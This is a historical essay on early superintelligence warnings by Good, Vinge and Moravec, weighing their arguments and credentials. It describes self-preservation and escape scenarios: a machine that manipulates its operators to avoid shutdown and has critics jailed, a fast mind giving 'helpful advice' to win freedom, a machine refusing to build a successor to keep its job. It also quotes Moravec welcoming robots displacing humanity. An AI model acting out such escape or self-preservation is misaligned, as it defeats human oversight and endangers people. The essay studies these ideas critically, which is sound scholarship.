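# Why warnings about machine superintelligence fell to philosophers, futurists and transhumanists

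## What the warning says and who counts as an outsider

Superintelligence means a machine intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. From the early 1960s to around 2014, most people who publicly warned that such a machine might escape human control did not build artificial intelligence (AI) for a living. I. J. Good was a statistician. Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. The Extropians were a libertarian-leaning movement with a magazine and an email list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, had no academic credentials, and Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, was a philosopher. The exception was Hans Moravec, a roboticist. Several of them also wanted technology to help people overcome ageing and death, and critics have cited that as a reason to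 doubt the argument.

Admirers and mockers of the warning about machine superintelligence often had different claims in mind. The reason it fell to philosophers, futurists and transhumanists to give the warning depends on which claim is meant.

### Three claims

Leaving aside dates and the details of particular scenarios, the warning is that machines may surpass human intelligence, that the change may be fast, and that control may fail. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), at the Singularity Institute, made the case in nearly the same steps: human-level AI, then runaway growth in machine intelligence, then either ruin or great benefit, depending on whether anyone controls it.

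The claim about ability is the oldest. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways to get superhuman intelligence: a computer might have it, a large network might have it, people might join so closely with their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge acknowledged that it might never arrive if the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle were right in arguing against thinking machines, or if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed. The computers of the day could then be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. The warning does not require a machine that feels anything, though, because a program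 that plans better than its owners is a hazard to them either way.

The claim about speed rests mostly on Good's idea that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine skilled enough at it could design a better one, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separated it from two stronger ideas, a matching explosion in speed and a growth of intelligence towards infinity, and treated both as optional. Vinge argued for speed by analogy. He said that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which works only through trials in the world, because they can run experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap over people. Vinge admitted that he had nothing better than this analogy to offer on what would follow.

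The clearest early source for the claim about control is Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described two ways of losing control. An owner may give the machine the wrong purpose. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles he cannot sell. Or the owner may notice the error too late, because the machine acts faster than people can follow and they do not know when to turn it off. Each failure makes the other worse, since a mistaken purpose does little damage if someone catches it in time. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave an extreme example of the wrong purpose, in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all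 the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Wiener's did not depend on superintelligence. The learning machines he was considering played checkers, beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and were still clumsy in the endgame. He thought the brain would stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects machines to surpass people soon, but he also expects people to fare well. Bostrom (2005) reported in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that some transhumanists thought a sudden change likely, while others expected AI to bring no sudden change at all. So showing that progress will be slow does not show that people will keep control of the machines, although slow progress would give people more chances to spot a mistaken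 purpose and correct it.

### The forecast and the hope

Those claims rely heavily on the word "may", but the people who made them sometimes made stronger predictions. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

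The AI field's own unmet promises brought on "AI winters", periods when funding and confidence collapsed, and made people take talk of thinking machines less seriously. But someone who predicts the wrong date for AI has misjudged the pace of progress, which has no bearing on whether people could control such machines. Muehlhauser (2012) made a similar distinction in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. He left out works that argued only that AI was possible, or that only tried to predict when it would arrive.

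The hope is harder to separate from the warning, because the same people often voiced both. Good opens his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also calls that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge included that condition when he quoted the passage in 1993. Bostrom's quotation in his history of transhumanism ends just before it, so the passage reads like a promise. Vinge named human extinction as one possible outcome, and in the same essay he daydreamed about a universe of benevolent gods, adding that one of his wishes might be to become one.

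A sceptical reader of such material could easily treat everyone in it alike. The astronomer Martin Rees grouped Vinge with Kurzweil, although Vinge feared the Singularity and Kurzweil looked forward to it. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023), Rees placed both men at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming Singularity to belief in the Rapture.

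### Transhumanism, the Singularity and existential risk

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing, death and present levels of intelligence. The word seems to come from the biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, who in 1957 wanted a name for the belief that the human species could transcend itself. The organised movement is much younger. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* dates the first fully developed transhumanist philosophy to the Principles of Extropy of 1990, the Extropians' statement of their values. Bostrom, himself a transhumanist, wrote that transhumanism does not depend on whether superintelligence or any similarly radical technology is feasible. The three claims also don't require a wish to live forever. Since neither view requires the other, the overlap between the two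 groups needs a historical explanation.

The meaning of "the Singularity" has been less stable. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge first used the idea in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He defined the Singularity as the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable, and thought that without superhuman minds there would only be a glut of technical riches. Chalmers later used the word for the intelligence explosion itself. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gave it an optimistic meaning, and by 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon were wary of the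 word because it had become associated with claims they did not want to defend.

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He roughly ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction by probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. Many readers first met the warning about superintelligence alongside these other risks, and Bostrom conceded that the simulation might strike some of them as frivolous beside nuclear war.

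The definition also includes a transhumanist value. Bostrom counts a future in which people survive but never develop into "posthumanity" as an existential disaster. Someone who does not want to become posthuman may see little disaster in that. But the extinction half of the definition does not depend on wanting to become posthuman, and that half is enough to support the warning.

### Three measures of standing

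The earliest serious warnings came from inside computing and cybernetics. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave his warning in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which *Science* then printed as an article. The AI field, which began under that name in 1956, had these respectable sources close at hand, so it is puzzling that it did not carry the warning on.

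There were exceptions. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described, in a 1979 book, how hard it would be to match the goals of smarter machines to human ones. But there was little continuity between the early warnings and later writing. Muehlhauser's timeline of the idea runs from 1863 to 1993 and has no entry for Wiener. Sinick (2013), a contributor to LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, came upon Wiener's 1960 article and was struck by how strongly it overlapped with the forum's own discussions of AI risk (*Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*).

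People who call the later carriers "outsiders" may mean any of three things, and it helps to ask about each on its own:

- Does the speaker do AI research or build AI systems for a living?
- Does the speaker hold an academic post, or publish where reviewers check the work?
- Does the speaker have a public tie to transhumanism, through membership, self-description or regular company?

Research experience matters because it teaches people what machines can do and how often they disappoint. It also gives them a salary and their field's reputation to protect, so an insider's silence is weaker evidence than it looks. An academic post shows that colleagues trusted the speaker's competence in some subject, which may not be the one at issue. Expertise in statistics, for example, does not include knowing how to keep a clever machine under control. A tie to transhumanism raises the suspicion of wishful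 thinking, since someone who longs for superintelligence may find reasons to think it near. It is less obvious why the same longing would lead anyone to call it deadly.

Every measure has borderline cases. A speaker can hold a university post and still publish the warning without peer review. Chalmers observed in 2010 that discussion of the Singularity after Good had taken place largely outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter described a similar path for the idea, from science fiction to popular science magazines and finally to serious philosophers. That path fits Vinge fairly well, but it leaves out Wiener, who published in *Science*, and Good, whose paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*. Ties to transhumanism also changed over time. Timelines Wiki says that AI safety organisations were closely connected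 to transhumanism from 2000 to 2012 and separated from it after that.

Each question needs a separate answer for everyone who later gave the warning, and even the three earliest do not fit the picture of amateurs lecturing experts. Good was a statistician, but the title page of his paper lists his addresses as Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. His own note to the paper, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, traces it partly to a talk in the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineers' meeting in January 1963. That makes him a borderline insider on research and clearly one on academic standing. He also had no organised transhumanist movement to join in 1965, since Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transhumanism* dates the first formal meetings to the 1980s.

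Vinge had a university post but did little or no AI research. He presented his 1993 essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium, then published a version in *Whole Earth Review*, a general magazine. He had a real but loose connection with transhumanists. A selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) shows him arguing about the Singularity, at least as a guest, on the Extropians' email list in September 1998.

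Moravec worked on robots at Carnegie Mellon University and was an insider. In 1988 he wrote that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but argued for building them anyway because a culture has to keep growing to survive plagues, asteroids and other accidents. Ten years later he called them the children of our minds. Of the three men, he knew the most about building machines and was the most at ease with the idea that they would take over. Yudkowsky is the one who looks like the amateur of the caricature, but he founded his institute thirty-five years after Good's paper.

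## I. J. Good: a statistician's warning, 1959–1982

Irving John Good was Alan Turing's chief statistician for much of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes that the British chess champion Hugh Alexander recruited Good, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. After the war Good joined the University of Manchester, where his former section head wanted to develop a general-purpose computer. In 1967 he left Oxford for Virginia Tech, which made him a distinguished professor of statistics and paid him more than its president.

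Good was a Bayesian, who treated a probability as a degree of belief to be revised as evidence comes in. He remarked in 1965 that Bayesians were still a minority among statisticians, so he was used to holding an unpopular view inside a respectable profession. He did not make a career in AI research, and his readers in 1965 could not have known that he had helped to run some of the first electronic computing machines, because he and the other codebreakers had sworn to keep their work secret for thirty years.

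### From the perceptron to the explosion

Good first stated the warning in full at the end of a lecture that he gave at an IBM research laboratory in December 1958. The lecture was about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt wanted to learn to tell classes of shapes apart without anyone programming the distinctions. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems. The first contribution he credited to Rosenblatt was choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity for it.

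On the last page of the text, Good considered what would happen if such work succeeded. Once someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. This might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

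He also thought people would have little time to adjust. He expected no mechanical brain to be very useful until it was close to some critical size, so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He therefore recommended more AI research as a precaution. He thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, since this would lengthen the transition and let people adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain was twenty years away, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put it between the early 1970s and the late 1980s.

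The idea predated the lecture. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a book of speculations that he edited, Good (1962) traced it to a remark he had made in a statistics journal in 1951. The chapter describes in more detail how the explosion could happen. The main problem, he suggested, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would probably cost many times as much, and one with that of the baby Newton a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

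The 1962 chapter is lighter in tone, and the dangers it describes are smaller. Good worried about overpopulation, unemployment and conflict between machines, and he proposed that there should eventually be a single "oracle" under United Nations control. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He kept the condition that the machines be properly "motivated", and he answered the objection that a machine without feelings cannot have motives by pointing out that homing missiles already behave as if they had them.

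### The argument of 1965

The version that people quote comes from his 1965 paper, and it takes up one paragraph. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
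4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. This is the intelligence explosion.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 1 defines the machine but doesn't show that anyone will build it. Good's argument that someone would was partly economic. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on television that nobody needed a machine with the intelligence of a man, because people could make human brains more easily in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

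Step 3 relies on the unstated assumption that, because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a machine that is better than people at design should be able to improve on their work, including the machine itself. That follows if one person designed it. But the definition compares the machine with any single person, and a computer is usually the work of many people over many years. A machine could be a better engineer than any individual and still be slower than the whole industry that produced it. Good could reply that people can build more copies, but then the explosion depends on money and factories as well as intelligence.

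The argument depends mostly on step 4. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but steps 1 to 3 establish only one round of improvement. An explosion also requires that the gains from later rounds not shrink too quickly. If each new machine gained half as much over its predecessor as the one before had gained, the improvements could go on forever without their total exceeding twice the first gain. Good considered a related problem in a note to the 1962 chapter, where he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise and end up "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can grow too large. He thought there were better explanations of why people are not cleverer, such as that a bigger head would make them top-heavy. That is a reason to think the human brain is not the limit, but we can't infer from it how fast machines would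 improve beyond that point.

He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good treated this as a possible obstacle to the explosion and answered that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. But a machine that disobeys to protect its job is not docile, and Good's answer makes it more powerful.

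The warning is in the proviso to step 5, and it requires far fewer assumptions than the explosion does. A single ultraintelligent machine that was not docile would be dangerous even if it never designed a successor. The proviso is also odd, because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they would already need some control over it to trust the answer. He did not explain how to make the machine docile enough for that. He had been clearer in his 1959 lecture, where he told designers to give the machine the right aim at the start.

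### A case for building the machine

After the opening claim about human survival, much of Good's 1965 discussion of the machine's value reads like an appeal for research money. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, and hoped that what people and computers achieved together by about 1980 would encourage large grants.

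Good raised the danger while estimating the machine's value. He judged it worth far more than Keynes, but added that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant. In the same passage he asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one. He admitted that such remarks might look fanciful, but said that to him they were "very real and urgent". Although the paper can be read as a warning, Good wanted the machine built soon and thought it would give people a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

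Very little of the paper's roughly fifty pages of text concerns the danger. The section on ultraintelligent machines and their value takes up about four pages, mostly on chess programs, neurons and radio transmitters. The sentences on control, redundancy and social problems would fit on a single page. The section on cell assemblies takes up twenty pages. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to a group of neurons, an "assembly", that fire together. Good added smaller groups, "subassemblies", which stay active after the assembly has stopped and help to set off the next one.

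He used this theory to explain memory and meaning. If people can express each idea in a hundred ways, a brain that linked every wording of one idea to every wording of another would need 10,000 links, while a brain that stored meanings would need one. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would also have to handle meanings, and that a large neural network might learn them through reward and punishment, much as a child does. A reader in 1965 would reasonably have taken the paper to be a speculative theory of the brain that opened with some remarks on the future. Good himself repeated in his conclusions that the machine would be the last invention people need make, but left out the condition that it be docile.

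### Safeguards by 1980

Five years later, Good (1970) discussed the danger at greater length in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He proposed that someone start an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good argued that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the effects would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, which he said was his main reason for raising the subject.

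Good also answered the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off. In his account, the machine could recommend paying its operators well and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. The early steps need no force, because people only have to take advice that looks sensible. The story assumes that the machine would try to stay on, and Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines as they should watch that of politicians.

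Elsewhere in the article, Good was less alarmed. He imagined a future in which people had died out and unconscious machines carried on. He gave this "zombie world" a utility of zero and ranked it above the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he thought those societies had negative utility. Few people trying to persuade others to prevent extinction would use that comparison.

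Nobody founded the association by his deadline, and the Singularity Institute came thirty years after the proposal. In 1982 Good returned to the problem of giving a machine good aims. He imagined a machine that would work out general theories from discussions of ethics and many examples of behaviour that people had called ethical. But philosophers had worked on the problems of ethics for 2,500 years and were still nowhere near solving them. Good did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve them. This approach has the same weakness as his 1965 proviso, because people would be relying on the machine's honesty before they had settled what its aims should be.

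### Who took it up

In 1965 Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. He did try to reach them. *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (Toon, 2016) reports that he wrote an article for *New Scientist* that year disputing the common view that a machine could never be as intelligent as a human. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* records that Stanley Kubrick consulted him for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film in which the computer HAL 9000 turns paranoid.

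Scholarly interest is harder to find. In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz reworked Good's opening sentence to say that human survival may depend on building the machine early, and added that the machine might instead take over and make people redundant. Vinge quoted the 1965 argument in 1993. In Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the only non-fiction entries between 1970 and Moravec's 1988 book are Lukasiewicz's piece and two by Good. Muehlhauser called the timeline incomplete and listed only new ideas, so it would miss people who repeated the argument, but he was looking for this kind of writing and had research assistants. By one later account, the 1970 article was briefly famous because Good had let slip details of his secret wartime work in it, and no article cited it for its discussion of superintelligence until 2012.

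Good's case counts against the idea that the warning went unheard because transhumanists were giving it. He had strong credentials, was not labelled a transhumanist, and published in both a computing series and an environmental journal, yet few scholars responded. His case is weaker evidence about what a respected scientist could have achieved by trying harder. Good put the warning into a few sentences of a paper that argued for building the machine, predicted dates that passed without one, and proposed an association that he does not seem to have started. Wiener's 1960 article is a better test because the danger was its main subject, and later writers still overlooked it.

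### The change of mind

Barrat reports that Good later reversed the first sentence of his 1965 paper. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. In it he recalled the sentence, put it in the context of the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to end their rivalry by merging.

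The evidence for this is one document and one witness. No one read the biography aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, gave Barrat a copy after Good's death, and Barrat thinks she was probably the only person who knew it existed. Before she found the paper, she had already told Barrat that Good had changed his mind, which makes a misreading less likely. But both the document and her recollection reached the public through Barrat, who was writing a book about how AI could end the human era.

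In 2005 Virginia Tech reissued three pages under the original title, and the abstract still gives Good's claim that survival depends on the machine. This hardly contradicts Barrat, because a reprint normally keeps the old wording. In the biography, Good only "suspects" that the word should change, so it is safer to say that he had come to doubt his old view than that he was sure of the opposite. If Barrat quotes the biography accurately, Good's most pessimistic statement stayed among his papers for over a decade and can't have influenced how anyone received the warning in that time.

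## Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec: two computer scientists on machine successors

When Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument in 1993, he wrote that Good had foreseen runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be a tool for people than people are tools for rabbits. He took his evidence on computer hardware from a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both men expected machines to surpass human ability within a few decades, but they disagreed about how much people should mind.

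### Why Vinge thought nobody could hold it back

Vinge saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence, and having several made him more confident that one would work. All except the biological route depended largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. He expected the software to be harder, with many false starts, so the first self-aware machine would probably run on hardware much more powerful than a brain. He thought its arrival might surprise even the researchers, who would believe they were only adjusting some parameters.

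Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had suggested that people could use superhuman machines safely if they confined them physically and examined their results, or if they built rules into them. Vinge argued against confinement by asking the reader to imagine being a prisoner in a house, able to communicate only through a narrow channel with masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do a year's thinking in about half a minute of the masters' time, and so would have ample time to devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge called a mind like this, human in quality but much faster, "weakly superhuman". He expected a strongly superhuman mind to differ from a human one in more than speed, and doubted that a dog could reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking.

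The example makes escape plausible but not certain, because the masters can refuse advice or take their time checking it, and the prisoner has to wait for them to act. But people would have built the machine for its advice, so refusing all of it would defeat the purpose. Good had told a similar story in 1970, about a machine whose sensible recommendations keep its operators from switching it off.

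Vinge thought that if built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, were strict enough to make a machine safe, they would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them. He expected people in competition with one another to prefer the abler machine. He used the same reasoning against a ban. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law forbidding one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He believed this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

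Vinge's arguments against rules and against a ban therefore both depend on competition between rivals. If rivals could agree to hold back and could check on one another, neither argument would hold. He did not examine any case in which rivals had done this, although states had signed a treaty against biological weapons twenty-one years earlier.

He doubted that human extinction was the most frightening possibility, and pointed to the ways people treat animals. The new minds might keep human-level minds as components. Some would only process signals, while others would be quite human-like but so single-minded that a person like them in 1993 would be put in a mental hospital.

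Vinge still thought people could influence how the change began. He proposed "intelligence amplification", using computers to make people cleverer instead of building a separate mind. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and developing the Internet as a joint tool of people and machines. He had hoped this path would be clearly safer, but conceded that he could not show it was. One of his informal reviewers had warned that amplified individuals would form a sinister elite. Vinge added that humans had evolved over millions of years to be competitive, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

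### The science fiction label

Vinge also won Hugo Awards for his science fiction, and he had been writing stories about enhanced minds for decades. His 1993 essay cites his story "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* printed in March 1966. It also cites his novella "True Names" (1981) for the point that a human-equivalent mind could run on weak hardware if its builders accepted slow thinking. Of the four works he cited for the spread of the idea of superhuman intelligence from the 1960s to the 1980s, three are fiction and the fourth is his 1983 *Omni* column.

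Vinge looked to fiction because writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology may do. He reported that these writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place superhuman beings millions of years in the future. A writer who expects such beings within decades has trouble setting a story about ordinary people even in an interplanetary empire.

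Fiction could bring the idea to people who would never read a computing series like the one that published Good, but it also gave journalists a short way to describe Vinge. In the early 1990s, Blair introduced Vinge as a "Science Fiction author" in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* before quoting him on the point at which extrapolation breaks down. Much later, the NZ Herald credited the term to "science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge" and dated it to 1993, ten years after the *Omni* column. The description is accurate, but it leaves out his university post. Vinge had also made it easy to describe him this way. Even in the essay he gave at the NASA-sponsored symposium, he cited Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* for a ban on thinking machines and a Greg Bear story for how quickly the change might come.

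The NZ Herald article was about a Cambridge project on existential risk that Martin Rees had helped to set up. In 2003, Rees had put Vinge at the "visionary fringe" or beyond it, though he was not complacent about the future himself. Rees recalled in *How soon will robots take over the world?* that he had called his 2003 book *Our Final Century?* and that his British publisher removed the question mark. In the same article, he wrote that scientists are often worse forecasters than science fiction writers.

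Rees was also an outsider to AI, so his remark shows how a prominent scientist saw the idea but is weak evidence about whether the idea was right. He later moved closer to part of Vinge's claim. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) wrote that experts disagreed about the timescale but hardly at all about the direction, since few doubted that machines would surpass people in more and more ways. This is consistent with his 2003 remark if he had objected to the dates and suddenness of the Singularity rather than to the idea of superior machines.

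### From the retina to the brain

Moravec was a roboticist who had helped to establish Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute in 1980, after spending most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to find its way across a room. He told Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile, that by 1979 the robot succeeded three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet. He came to believe that AI programs improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers, so he set out to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to match a person.

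The estimate, which Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explained at length, starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting on an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. Moravec counted computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

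100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS for the brain

According to Platt, a 1995 Pentium computer ran at about 200 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take about nineteen doublings, or 28 years if speed doubles every eighteen months, as Moravec said it had in the 1980s. He predicted that cheap machines this powerful would appear in the 2020s. Supercomputers would reach that speed earlier, but he doubted that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human being when millions of inexpensive humans were available, a joke Bowden had already made to Good.

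The result depends on what one counts. Moravec scaled up from the retina to the brain by volume. Scaling by number of neurons would lower his estimate to 1 million MIPS, since by his own figures the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, cited an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that is roughly ten thousand times higher than Moravec's. Sandberg and Bostrom were estimating the computing power needed to simulate the brain's network of neurons, whereas Moravec only wanted efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons.

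If computers keep improving exponentially, errors of this size have only a modest effect on the predicted date. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred moves the date by about seven doublings of computer power, or ten years at the pace of the 1980s.

A fast enough computer still needs a program. Moravec expected programs to follow because computer vision had improved as computers got faster. With 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, with 10 it could follow a complex grey patch, and with 100 it could follow a road. But his data stopped at around 10,000 MIPS, so he was extrapolating over a further factor of 10,000. He also used chess as a check. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power Moravec assigned to the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to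 chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

Moravec repeatedly pushed back his predictions for human-level machines. In the 1970s he expected them by the mid-1980s, but around 1978 he decided that they would take another twenty years. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that they would take forty years. In 2009 he thought they were still 20 or 30 years away, although Grace noted in 2015 that recent hardware prices were in line with his earlier estimate.

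Moravec was an insider by occupation, but he published this 1998 calculation where transhumanists would read it. Carnegie Mellon's entry for him lists the paper in the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

### Children who replace their parents

Moravec expected robots to take over human work in stages. He told Platt that by around 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people, and that a tax on automated companies could then support everyone from birth. When Platt suggested that such companies might cheat, Moravec agreed that the system was unstable. He thought the machines would need built-in laws, along with police and antitrust rules, and that creating the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

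He then described how control would end anyway. A company goes bankrupt and leaves its research robots in space, where nobody supervises them. They compete for matter and energy, evolve quickly, and in time want to use the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, adding that the takeover would be swift and painless.

Moravec accepted two of the three claims in the warning, that machines would surpass people and that people would lose control of them, but he welcomed the result. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot* (1998), he wrote that robots could "displace us from existence" rather quickly. This alarmed him less than it did many others because he regarded the machines as humanity's offspring. He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He wrote that "tame" superintelligences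 might look after people for a while, as some children look after elderly parents, but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones.

Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, a review column in *Analog*, explained why Moravec thought of robots as children. Moravec's reasoning was that people's minds make them distinctively human, so robots, which come from the mind, are our children in a more important sense than ordinary children, who come from the body. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but denied that this meant oblivion.

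The comparison with parents and children is weakest on why people die, which is where Moravec needed it most. Parents die whether or not they have children, while the people in his story die because the robots want what they have. He also expected the machines to stay interested in their makers, much as people today are interested in the origins of life on Earth. But the wild machines would have evolved by competing with one another, and he did not explain why that competition would favour the ones that cared about people. He told Platt that they might recreate human civilisation in a simulation, perhaps many times over, but that would not help someone who wanted to go on living in the original.

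Vinge's own best case was fairly close to this. In it, humans become their own successors and treat those who stay behind kindly. But a person who lived forever would have to keep growing, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling so large a mind could have for its original self. He saw a possible loss even when a human gradually becomes something greater, while Moravec saw none in people dying out and robots that were never human carrying on. Someone could accept all of Moravec's forecasts and still disagree with him about this, because knowing how to build robots does not settle what is worth preserving.

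### What the reviewers argued about

Moravec's books had the outward signs of serious work. Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* and Oxford University Press published *Robot*. *Book Reviews of ROBOT*, a list on his university web page, includes reviews from *Nature*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, as well as *Analog* and *Fantasy & Science Fiction*.

Moravec was widely reviewed, and some of his critics were harsh. Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus professor of computer science at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt, who reported this, added that Roger Penrose had twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific" in *The New York Review of Books*. Vinge told Platt that Moravec went beyond the wildest extremes of the other technological optimists, then quickly explained that he meant it as praise.

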